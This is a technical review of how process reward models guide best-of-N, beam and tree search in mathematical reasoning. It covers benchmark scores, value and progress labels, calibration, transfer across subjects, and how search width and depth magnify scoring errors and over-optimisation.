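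Good error detection doesn't seem to hurt selection either. Of the 521 flawed solutions with right answers in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located the error in about 66% and Skywork-PRM-7B in about 17%. The 72B model also has the highest best-of-8 accuracy of all, which would be surprising if strictness greatly hurt selection. Its size may help, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which located the error in 56%, also beats every other PRM of similar size. The argument about tolerance may explain small reversals, such as the one between judge and Monte Carlo labels, but it doesn't show that developers have to choose between strictness and accuracy.

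### Why sound reasoning still matters

A search can raise its measured accuracy by favouring solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The benchmark penalises PRMs for tolerating such reasoning, though the tolerance may be harmless if only the final answer matters. Wrong reasoning does matter when people read the solution to learn from it, when it serves as training data, or when the task is a proof and has no final answer to check.

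In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions with correct answers for gaps in logic, calculation errors and misused concepts. They tested Llama and Qwen2.5-Math policy models with best-of-N, weighted voting, DVTS and MCTS. Every method produced flawed solutions with correct answers, and using more computation for sampling or search didn't make them much less common.

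Both tree searches used Skywork-PRM-7B, one of the PRMs that miss most such errors on ProcessBench. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether search with a stricter PRM would produce sounder solutions. That seems plausible, but search accuracy can't measure this benefit. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting a step-level score alongside outcome accuracy because the two measure different properties.

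### Training for value

If search depends on identifying promising partial solutions, developers could train PRMs to do that directly. The clearest evidence comes from two baselines in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. One learned from step labels, and the other, an outcome-supervised value model (OVM), learned to predict at every step whether the final answer would be right.

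The OVM did better by 9.1 to 15.4 points in all 12 beam search settings, which covered two backbones, two problem sets and three choices for the number of continuations per path. With a 4-billion-parameter backbone, it also roughly matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on MATH500 and beat it by 3.2 to 9.2 points on Gaokao.

The 12 settings share problems and a policy model, so they aren't independent tests. The two kinds of labels also came from different datasets, which could explain part of the gap. But the same pattern appears in the two RSP variants trained on a single kind of label, where value training improved search without improving the benchmark score.

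Nikulkov's temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM) also trains a reward model to estimate value. An ordinary reward model is trained only on its score for the complete response, so its scores partway through are mostly noise. TCRM adds a penalty when an intermediate score differs from the final score, and another when it differs from the score at the next token. Together, these penalties push each intermediate score towards the average final score expected from that point.

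With Llama 3.1 8B, TCRM raised the accuracy of choosing the better of two half-finished responses from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy on complete responses barely changed. Choosing between unfinished responses is closer to what search requires than finding the first error is. Nikulkov didn't run a search, so we don't know whether TCRM would guide one better than its low ProcessBench score of 44.9 suggests.

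### Training for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that even a perfect value estimate can be a poor guide when the beam is narrow. A step can score highly just because the path was already promising before it. They therefore also measure progress, which is the change in the chance of success that the step causes:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

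Suppose one step lowers the chance of reaching a correct answer from 0.60 to 0.55, while a step on another path raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by value, the chance after the step, puts the first step ahead. Setlur and colleagues instead rank by value + α × progress, where progress is the change in that chance and α sets its weight. The scores are 0.55 − 0.05α and 0.50 + 0.20α, so the second step ranks higher whenever α is above 0.2. Keeping it lets the search explore a different approach.

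In this simple form, measuring progress changes only how steps on different paths compare. Sibling steps start from the same partial solution, so subtracting that solution's chance of success leaves their order unchanged. But Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a second language model, called the prover, which can rank siblings differently from the policy model. A very strong prover would succeed from almost any step and a very weak one from almost none, so with either, good and bad steps would get similar scores. The best prover is somewhere in between and can be weaker than the policy model.

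Setlur and colleagues use the name process advantage verifiers (PAVs) for PRMs trained to predict this progress. With Gemma 2 policy models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, beam search guided by PAVs was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM, using the same amount of compute. This comparison changes both the reward model and the selection method, so the gain can't be attributed to progress labels alone. They also report that search worked better when they added progress to value than when they used value alone. Their paper appeared two months before ProcessBench, so they couldn't test whether the benchmark would have predicted the gain.

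Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, compared Monte Carlo labels with progress (PAV) labels on the same 80,000 solutions, using the same backbone. Switching to PAV labels raised the PRMBench score from 38.8 to 49.6, and their published efficiency ratios imply a ProcessBench F1 about 31% higher. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 45.4% to 47.2%, a gain of nine problems, which is less than one standard error, so it may be due to chance. However, their PRMs chose among complete solutions, where knowing which unfinished path to extend is of little benefit.

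## Checking the match between reward model, policy model and problems

A ProcessBench score measures how well a PRM judges mathematical solutions written by twelve models from 2024. In a search, the PRM scores what the developer's policy model writes about the developer's problems. That text can differ from the benchmark's in style and step length, and the problems can differ in difficulty and subject. A PRM that handles one of these differences well may fail with another.

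### Writing style and step length

Liu and colleagues note that Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured steps, while Qwen models write longer responses. ProcessBench shows less of this variation because one model redrew the step boundaries in all of its solutions. A search uses the policy model's own boundaries, and a long step has more places where the PRM can miss an error.

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured what unfamiliar text does to a reward model. Theirs chose the better of two summaries, and it had learned from English ones. Its accuracy was 72.3% on English summaries and 65.7% after machine translation of the summaries into French, Spanish or German. Translating only the texts to be summarised lowered accuracy less, to 70.3%. Since guessing would score 50%, the larger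 drop removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance. (Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to random word changes, but those belong to a separate experiment.)

Translation changes text far more than a switch from Llama to Qwen does, and this reward model judged whole summaries, so a PRM could lose much more or less accuracy. But changing the responses reduced accuracy more than changing the prompts did, which is a reason to recheck a PRM after replacing the policy model, even if the problems stay the same.

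### Labels that depend on the policy model

A new policy model also changes the value labels that a PRM should predict, since they depend on which model finishes the solution.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, had a Qwen2.5 model and a Llama 3.1 model each complete 1,000 solutions from every step. They labelled a step correct for a model if at least one of that model's completions from it reached the right answer. The two models' labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions.

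They also trained two PRMs on the same solutions, one with labels from the Qwen model's completions and one with labels from a language model that judged each step. In best-of-N, the judge-labelled PRM was ahead by 1.8 to 3.4 points on the Qwen model's solutions and by 7.8 to 9.4 points on the Llama model's. The completion labels therefore seem to have worked better for scoring the Qwen model's own solutions. But the Llama model was also much less accurate, which left more room for a better PRM to help.

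A PRM trained on the policy model's own outputs can beat one with a higher public benchmark score because its training data matches that model's style and its labels reflect that model's strengths and weaknesses, which ProcessBench doesn't test.

There is little evidence for the advantage in practice. Liu and colleagues cite work on outputs from models such as DeepSeek-R1, in which reranking by the model's internal signals beat reranking by external PRMs by at least 3.3% in final-answer accuracy. That work compared ways of choosing among complete solutions and did not test search.

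### Harder problems and overestimated success

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested whether a PRM's scores match actual success rates. Six policy models each wrote eight solutions to each problem, then completed every partial solution eight times. For each partial solution, the researchers compared the share of successful completions with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

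The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the gap between average score and actual success rate within groups of similarly scored partial solutions, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. An error of 0.10 means scores are off by about 10 percentage points on average. AIME here means the 60 competition problems from 2024 and 2025.

| Policy model | Error on MATH500 | Error on AIME |
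|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.51 |

Most of the errors are overestimates. On MATH500 they are largest for the two Llama models, partly because the PRM's input doesn't identify which model will finish the solution. On AIME they are largest for the two R1-Distill models, which learned to write long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The PRM may also overestimate partly because it was trained on correctness labels, which don't reflect how often the policy model fails after a valid step.

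A PRM with a large calibration error can still be useful for search. Park and colleagues point out that beam search and best-of-N need a PRM only to rank candidates correctly. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, which had the largest calibration error in the table, best-of-64 still raised accuracy from 14% for a single attempt to 27%. ReasonEval-7B, another PRM, had better calibrated scores to begin with, but best-of-N with it was often less accurate than a single attempt. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which weighted voting with PRMs trained on easier problems beat majority voting on harder problems by 8–10%.

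Calibration does matter when the system uses scores to decide how much to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is:

N = log(1 − C) ÷ log(1 − p), rounded up

At a success rate of 0.3, a 99% chance of at least one success (C = 0.99) requires 13 attempts. If the PRM overestimates the success rate as 0.9, the formula gives only two attempts, which have a 51% chance of producing a success. Park and colleagues observed this problem with Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500. Best-of-64 reached 47.6% accuracy, but when uncalibrated scores set the number of attempts, the system usually made just one and accuracy fell to 22.8%.

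They then fine-tuned the PRM to predict the measured success rates. This cut the calibration error for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500 to 0.09 and restored accuracy to 46.2% while using 64% of the full budget. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) used another method on the same six policy models and substantially improved calibration for PRMs whose rankings were already reliable. A developer running a search with a fixed budget should therefore check the ranking first.

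### Other subjects

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested mathematical PRMs on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. It used about 150 questions per subject, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy model. The table shows the accuracy of majority voting over 16 solutions and the points gained by weighted best-of-N, which weights each solution by its minimum step score.

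| Subject | Majority voting | Gain, Math-Shepherd | Gain, Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Psychology | 61.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 |

The Qwen PRM gained 4.8 points in mathematics (about seven questions) and 0.2 points in history (less than one question). It is probably Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, since Zeng and colleagues say it was trained on PRM800K and credit it to Zheng and colleagues. If so, it leads Math-Shepherd by 25 points on ProcessBench, yet Math-Shepherd gained more in physics, law and history. Those differences are too small to show that Math-Shepherd is better in those subjects, but the Qwen PRM's higher benchmark accuracy clearly helped very little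 outside mathematics.

A PRM may still help in these subjects, despite the small gains. Zeng and colleagues trained VersaPRM on synthetic solutions from all 14 subjects and report a gain of 7.9% over majority voting in law. (Their abstract gives the Qwen PRM a gain of 1.3% in law, but their table lists 0.35 points for it and 1.31 for Math-Shepherd.) VersaPRM also guided beam search and MCTS better than a mathematical PRM did.

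To test whether the range of subjects mattered, they trained one PRM on only the mathematical part of the data and another on a random sample of the same size. The PRM trained on the random sample did better, even in mathematics. Both had seen the MMLU-Pro question format, so familiarity with it can't explain the difference.

Code seems closer to mathematics. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues compared a PRM trained on mathematics with one trained on code, using three policy models and four coding benchmarks. The mathematical PRM did better in eight of the 12 combinations, tied in two and lost in two. It also beat majority voting in 11 of the 12.

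The base model may explain part of the contrast with law and history. Chen and colleagues built both PRMs on Qwen2.5-72B, a large general model. Zeng and colleagues found that VersaPRM did worse when built on a specialised mathematical model than when built on Llama, and they attribute this to the mathematical model's weaker general knowledge. A developer working outside mathematics should therefore consider the base model's general knowledge as well as the PRM's training data.

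### Long reasoning traces with self-correction

Many current policy models write long traces in which they try an approach, flag a mistake and start again. A benchmark that labels steps only up to the first error does not label the recovery.

Yang and colleagues tested three PRMs on traces that all ended in the right answer, some with no errors and others with errors that the model later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the error-free traces and 88% of the corrected ones. The shares were 93% and 59% for Skywork-PRM-7B, and 79% and 27% for Math-Shepherd. In a search, rejecting a corrected trace would discard a path to the right answer.

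Researchers have responded mainly by changing the labels. Yang and colleagues label a step wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in *AgentProcessBench* for agents that use tools, with a neutral label for reasonable exploration that achieves little. They tested the resulting scores in best-of-N. Jia and colleagues sketch a more general solution, which they present only as a concept. It would judge the current state of the reasoning, and a later step could delete or replace a faulty part of that state.

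*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects value labels with a language model, which reads the successful completions from a step and relabels the step as incorrect if they had to repair it. The new labels are better at marking errors, but they no longer show that the policy model can recover from those errors, information that a search could use.

However, models do not always recover from early mistakes. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports a 40% drop in accuracy when the first step of a long trace is wrong, and proposes pruning weak first steps early. Hard problems probably cause both wrong first steps and wrong answers, so the first step may account for only part of the drop.

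Two of these studies measured search accuracy on long traces. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-7B model to write such traces, then ran a search that sampled eight candidates for each step and kept the best one. They also measured how well each PRM classified individual steps, using labels that give credit for self-correction.

| PRM | Step-level F1 | Search accuracy, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
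| Yang and colleagues' PRM | 0.828 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.768 | 73.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 0.758 | 68.2 |
| Trained on Math-Shepherd data | 0.758 | 70.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.523 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.512 | 74.0 |

These figures give a Spearman correlation of 0.32 (n = 6, 95% interval −0.66 to 0.90), or −0.21 without Yang and colleagues' own PRM (n = 5). If the PRM trained on PRM800K has an F1 of 0.769, as its published precision and recall imply, the correlation for all six falls to 0.09. Skywork-PRM-7B again guides search well despite a low F1, which results from rejecting many correct steps. Labels that recognise self-correction therefore haven't clearly made F1 a better predictor of how well a PRM guides search. The study also tested 30 AIME problems, but the search solved only two to five with each PRM, too few to rank the PRMs.

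Park and colleagues used one PRM with several policy models. On MATH500, beam search beat best-of-64 by 1.4 to 6.0 points with the four ordinary models. With the two R1-Distill models, it trailed best-of-64 by 12.2 points for the Llama version and 3.6 for the Qwen version. An adaptive beam search, which sampled fewer continuations when recalibrated scores were high, raised the Llama version's accuracy from 70.2% to 85.4% with 40% of the budget. This may be because the PRM's choices among steps lowered accuracy on these traces and the adaptive search made fewer of them, though the recalibrated scores may also have contributed.

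### Testing the ranking of sibling steps

A developer can test a PRM on the right policy model and problems without running a search. The idea is to see how often the PRM prefers the sibling step from which the policy model is more likely to succeed:

1. Collect a few hundred problems with known answers that resemble those the system will face. Leave out problems that the policy model always or never solves, since their siblings will mostly tie.
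2. Have the policy model start a solution to each one, with the prompt, temperature and step boundaries that the search will use. Stop at a random step, so that the test covers early and late decisions.
3. Sample four alternative next steps and score each with every PRM under consideration.
4. Have the policy model complete the solution eight times from each alternative, and count the right answers.
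5. For each pair of siblings with different counts, check whether the PRM gave the more successful one the higher score. Count equal scores as half.

Here is an invented result for the pen problem:

| Next step | PRM score | Successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs | 0.9 | 7 |
| one pen costs 1.50 dollars | 0.7 | 1 |
| one pen costs 2/3 of a dollar | 0.6 | 3 |
| 12 pens cost 12 dollars | 0.2 | 0 |

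The PRM orders five of the six pairs correctly, an agreement of 83%. The step the PRM scores highest has a success rate of 88%, compared with an average of 34% across all four steps. This comparison is also worth recording because it matters more than the order of the weaker steps for a search that keeps one path.

Eight completions give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate. If two steps have true success rates of 0.7 and 0.4, the counts will put them in the wrong order about 7% of the time and tie 9% of the time. Even a perfect PRM would agree with only 93% of the untied pairs. In the example, the pair that the PRM got wrong had three successes against one, and the counts could easily have put those steps in the wrong order. A second batch of eight completions helps interpret the PRM's agreement rate. A PRM that agrees with the first batch as often as the second batch does is about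 as informative as eight fresh completions.

Pairs from the same problem aren't independent, so the number of problems limits the precision of the agreement estimate. With 200 problems and one pair from each, an agreement of 70% has a margin of error of about six points. Testing all the PRMs on the same pairs makes it possible to detect smaller differences between them.

With four siblings for each of 200 problems, the test needs 6,400 completions, eight from each sibling. The same completions can be used to test every PRM. Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 A100 hours to generate eight completions from each of nearly a million steps in long traces. At that rate, 800 siblings would take about 18 A100 hours.

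Beam search also compares steps from different lines of reasoning. A developer can test how well the reward model does this by having it compare separately generated partial solutions to the same problem. Park and colleagues' procedure produces such comparisons. They have published their success estimates for the six policy models, so a developer who uses one of those models can start without generating anything.

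The test has two weaknesses. Its completions are unguided, whereas in a real search the PRM also influences the later steps, so a step that looks poor in the test might do well with guidance. Also, none of the studies above measured whether agreement on siblings predicts search accuracy better than ProcessBench does. The case for the test is that it uses the right policy model and problems, and the PRM makes the same kind of choice as in the search.

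## How search depth and width magnify scoring errors

The sibling test measures how often a PRM gets one choice right. A search makes such a choice at every step, sometimes between two candidates and sometimes among dozens, so a PRM accurate enough for one search may not be accurate enough for another.

### Errors over many steps

We call a partial solution solvable if the policy model still has a realistic chance of reaching the right answer from it. In a search that keeps only one path, each step might have a 0.95 probability of leaving a solvable path solvable. The path would then still be solvable after ten steps with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, and after twenty with probability 0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

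| Chance of staying solvable at each step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

If a PRM raises the chance of choosing a correct step from 0.95 to 0.97, the chance that every step is correct rises by more than 18 percentage points over twenty steps, but by less than half as much over five. ProcessBench solutions are fairly short, whereas Wei and colleagues give depths of 8 to 20 as typical for MCTS on mathematics.

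The multiplication assumes that errors are independent and that the chance of a correct choice is the same at every step and on every problem. Real errors probably cluster on hard problems. If the chance of a correct choice is 0.99 per step on half the problems and 0.91 on the other half, the average at the first step is still 0.95, but 48% of paths survive twenty steps instead of 36%. A policy model that corrects its own mistakes can also recover from some bad choices. A wider beam reduces the effect too, because the search fails only when it has dropped every solvable path.

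### More candidates at each step

To see the effect of width, suppose every sibling is either good or bad. The PRM's score is the step's true quality plus random noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, drawn separately for each sibling. If exactly one of n siblings is good, the chance that it gets the top score is:

P = ∫ φ(x) × Φ(x + Δ/σ)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here Δ is the gap in quality between good and bad steps, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative probability. The integral runs over every value x of the good step's noise, and the power of Φ is the chance that all the bad steps score lower.

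| Quality gap | 2 siblings | 8 siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the noise (Δ = σ) | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Twice the noise (Δ = 2σ) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Choosing at random | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The same PRM looks much worse with eight siblings because any of the seven bad steps can get a lucky score. With eight siblings and a gap of twice the noise, the good step ranks first 71% of the time and in the top two 87% of the time. After five such choices in a row, a search still has a good path 18% of the time if it keeps one path and 49% of the time if it keeps two. The 49% figure is rough because a real beam of two would split its candidates between two paths.

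Sampling more siblings also raises the chance that at least one is good. Suppose each sibling is good with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and the gap equals the noise. The last column differs only in assuming that 5% of siblings are bad steps that the PRM always scores above everything else.

| Siblings | At least one is good | The top-scoring one is good | The same, with 5% overrated steps |
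|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.15 |

With random noise alone, the search misses a good sibling, when one exists, 20% of the time with two siblings and 34% of the time with eight. The search still gains overall, and always will in this model, because a higher score always makes a step more likely to be good.

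The last column rises and then falls. A search over 32 siblings includes an overrated step 81% of the time, and the search always selects that step. This is over-optimisation, and in this model it requires errors that consistently favour certain wrong steps. A PRM could make few such errors on a benchmark, where it scores a fixed set of solutions, but many in a wide search, which selects the highest-scoring steps.

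*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* attributes the decline to random noise. From a similar Gaussian model, the paper derives a largest useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² ÷ 2σ²)

The limit is about 3 candidates when the gap equals the noise, 8 when it is twice the noise and 91 when it is three times the noise. But the formula assumes exactly one good candidate, however many the search samples. The limit is roughly where the best bad candidate starts to outscore the good one on average. Beyond it, the search still does better than a random pick from the same candidates, so the formula doesn't show that search has become harmful.

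In the paper's experiments, beam search guided by Math-Shepherd was most accurate at the widest beam tested, which kept four of 16 candidate paths. Compared with sampling a single solution, this beam raised accuracy from 42.3% to 51.2% with a Mistral policy model, from 59.2% to 65.4% with Llama and from 71.7% to 75.1% with Qwen. Math-Shepherd has one of the lowest ProcessBench scores of the PRMs discussed so far, so even a weak PRM can improve on a single attempt at this width.

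The researchers also ranked paths by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the policy model. With this ranking, accuracy fell by 3.9 points with Mistral and 5.4 with Llama, and hardly changed with Qwen. The declines are uncertain because the standard errors at the widest beam were about 3 points. If they are real, a likely cause is that fluent steps can rank well by perplexity even when they are wrong.

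### Early signs of over-optimisation

In 2024, Snell and colleagues found outputs that fit this explanation when they ran searches with a PaLM 2 policy model and budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. The PRM evidently gave both kinds high scores.

They also sorted the problems into five difficulty levels. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth levels, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

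The sibling model may explain why search hurts results on easy problems. Suppose 95% of siblings are good and the rest are bad steps that score higher than the good ones. A step picked at random is then good 95% of the time, but the top-scoring step out of eight is good only 66% of the time. Search has little room to improve on the random pick, and each extra sibling adds another chance of choosing an overrated step.

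Lookahead search, which continues the solution from a step before scoring that step, generally did worst for a given budget. Snell and colleagues think this is because it exploits the PRM more strongly, although the extra steps it generates also count against its budget.

### A lower bound on selection failures

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse the problem mathematically. They treat a PRM score as the true value of a partial solution plus a bounded bias plus Gaussian noise. Their first theorem concerns a search that keeps one path and has both solvable and unsolvable candidates to choose from:

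chance of choosing an unsolvable path ≥ Φ(λ/σ)ˢ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ᵘ]

Here, s and u are the numbers of solvable and unsolvable candidates, Γ is the largest lead any solvable candidate has over any unsolvable one before noise, and λ is a cutoff that can take any value. The first factor is the chance that no solvable candidate gets noise above λ. The second is the chance that at least one unsolvable candidate gets noise above λ + Γ. When both happen, the search picks an unsolvable candidate.

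When one candidate is solvable and its lead equals the noise, the best choice of λ gives a lower bound on the failure rate of 0.10 with one unsolvable candidate and 0.35 with seven. The exact rates in the sibling model are 0.24 and 0.61, so the bound is loose, but it rises with the number of unsolvable candidates as the exact rate does.

A second theorem adds the chance that the policy model produces no solvable candidate. A weak policy model makes both problems worse because it produces fewer solvable candidates and more unsolvable ones. The failure rates compound over the steps, as in the 0.95 example. For a beam that keeps w paths, at least w unsolvable candidates must pass the cutoff together, which is less likely but still possible.

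According to the abstract, unsolvable paths become more likely to get spuriously high scores as reasoning gets deeper. In the paper's theoretical model, however, neither the noise nor the limit on bias increases from one step to the next, and only the cumulative chance of at least one mistake must grow. The theorems also don't prove that adding candidates lowers accuracy, because more candidates include more solvable paths too.

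### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan propose a remedy that needs no retraining. Ordinary beam search keeps the m candidates with the highest total score. Their maximin search keeps the set with the highest value of:

total score − B × √(sum of the similarities between all pairs in the set, counting each path with itself)

The similarities run from 0 to 1 and come from the PRM's internal representations of the paths. B sets how large the PRM's errors might be. The penalty is based on the idea that a PRM probably makes similar errors on similar paths. If so, the penalty equals the largest total error possible for that set, and the search picks the set with the best worst case.

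Suppose a PRM overrates the faulty 1.50-dollar opening to the pen problem and gives two wordings of it 0.90 and 0.88, while the valid pack opening gets 0.80. The two wordings have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the pack opening. With B = 0.3, the possible pairs compare as follows:

| Pair kept | Total score | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both faulty wordings | 1.78 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
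| First faulty wording and pack opening | 1.70 | 0.44 | 1.26 |
| Second faulty wording and pack opening | 1.68 | 0.44 | 1.24 |

Ordinary beam search would keep two paths with the same mistake, while maximin search keeps the valid opening. But when the search keeps only one path, as in the first theorem, the penalty is the same for every candidate, so maximin search changes nothing.

The experiments used two small policy models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, with Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. Each search had a budget of 16 or 64 paths and kept a quarter of them at each step. These are the accuracies on MATH500:

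| Policy model and budget | Best-of-N | Ordinary PRM-guided beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen, 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi, 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi, 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

The researchers also tested GSM8K and the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, bringing the total to 16 settings. Ordinary beam search did worse than best-of-N in nine and better in five. Maximin search beat best-of-N in 11 and tied with it in the other five. This result is more useful than a gain over ordinary beam search alone, since a developer could always use best-of-N instead.

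Joo and Klabjan report average improvements of 17–35% over ordinary beam search. Averages calculated from their published accuracies are smaller, at about 3% to 28% depending on the policy model and budget. The larger averages come mostly from AIME. With Qwen and 16 paths, accuracy on AIME 2024 rises from 8.9% to 16.7%, an 88% relative improvement but only seven more right answers in 90 attempts. For Phi with 64 paths on the same problems, the paper's text reports a rise from 6.7% to 13.3%, while its table shows a rise from 7.8% to 8.9%. On MATH500 the gains are 0.6 to 4.4 points, or 3 to 22 problems.

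Ordinary beam search was also more accurate with 64 paths than with 16 in all eight comparisons. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the remedy than for a decline in accuracy at large budgets, at least up to 64 paths.

In a further test on 100 MATH500 problems, Joo and Klabjan added random noise to the PRM's scores. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 lowered ordinary beam search's accuracy by a relative 12.7%, or nine or ten problems, and maximin search's by about one problem. If the scores run from 0 to 1, noise that large hides most of the information in them. Ordinary beam search still kept most of its accuracy, which suggests that the PRM's choices mattered little on many of these problems.

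### Why search can beat sampling whole solutions

Despite these errors, search has an advantage on long problems. Suppose each step the policy model writes is sound with probability 0.8. A twenty-step solution is then sound only 1.2% of the time, and a set of four includes a sound one 4.5% of the time. A search that samples four candidates at every step and keeps one generates as much text as those four solutions. If it always kept a sound step when one was available, it would produce a sound solution 97% of the time. If it did so 95% of the time, it would still succeed 35% of the time.

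In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove that the main computational requirement of their version of beam search, which discards rarely sampled continuations, grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. Existing guarantees for best-of-N can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with that length.

Their search ranks partial solutions by their probability under the policy model and uses a reward model only on complete ones, so the result doesn't directly cover PRM-guided search. The result also requires the right path to be more probable than every alternative at every length, by a clear margin. They construct a case that violates this condition, in which a search that keeps one path loses the right answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. The advantage of search therefore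 depends on ranking partial solutions well.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that beam search's advantage over repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently, shrank as the budget grew. They used 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and DeepSeekMath as policy models, and OVMs and PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd data as scorers.

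On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led repeated sampling by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution. Repeated sampling was ahead when each produced 16 solutions, and it led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH500, repeated sampling led by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions.

These figures measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is right. More varied solutions tend to raise coverage, and search reduces variety by design. A system that can check answers exactly, such as one that writes formal proofs, can pick out a right solution whenever one was generated. Most systems have to pick one answer without knowing which is right, so the results don't show that best-of-N would have been more accurate than search.

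Yu and colleagues examined failed OVM-guided searches that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. In 77% to 89% of these searches, the candidates at some step included one or more solvable paths, but the search kept none of them. The study counted a path as solvable if any of its completions (four on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer, so some of the dropped paths may have had little chance of success.

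Yu and colleagues then replaced strict ranking with a random draw that only slightly favoured higher scores. The share of steps at which at least one solvable path survived rose by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on two sets of problems from difficulty levels that the models had not trained on. Strict ranking had apparently filled the beam with similar paths, which is the same weakness that maximin search is meant to fix. They didn't report whether the change improved final answers.

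### How accurate the scorer must be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) controlled the scorer's accuracy directly. A CodeLlama policy model wrote database queries, or Python programs to solve GSM8K problems. The researchers scored each query or program against the correct result, then reversed a set share of the scores at random. At an accuracy of 0.8, for example, one score in five was wrong.

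One study compared choosing among five complete programs, a form of best-of-N, with a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The tree search completed each partial program several ways, scored the results and gave the partial program the best of those scores. When the scorer's accuracy was 0.8 or below, tree search consistently did worse than best-of-N. At 0.9, its performance rose sharply and overtook best-of-N, but it was at least 10 to 20 times slower.

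Width helps explain such a sharp change. If a reversed score makes a wrong program look perfect, then at least one of eight wrong programs will look perfect 83% of the time at an accuracy of 0.8. The chance is 57% at 0.9 and 34% at 0.95. Taking the best score from several completions makes a tree search especially vulnerable to these reversals.

Even a perfect scorer didn't guarantee good early choices. On one set of database problems, tree search with perfect scores solved 29.3%, while a method that repeatedly revised a complete program solved 32.7%, though the gap was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues found that in 12 of the 25 problems only the revision method solved, tree search had picked the wrong partial program from several with equal scores. Such ties can occur early in a search, when no completion is right yet and every score is zero.

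They also tested language models as scorers by measuring how often each preferred a correct program to a wrong one. GPT-4-Turbo did so 93.8% of the time on GSM8K but only about 76% on the database tasks. Tree search brought negligible gains with scorers like these. Newer models would probably score programs more accurately.

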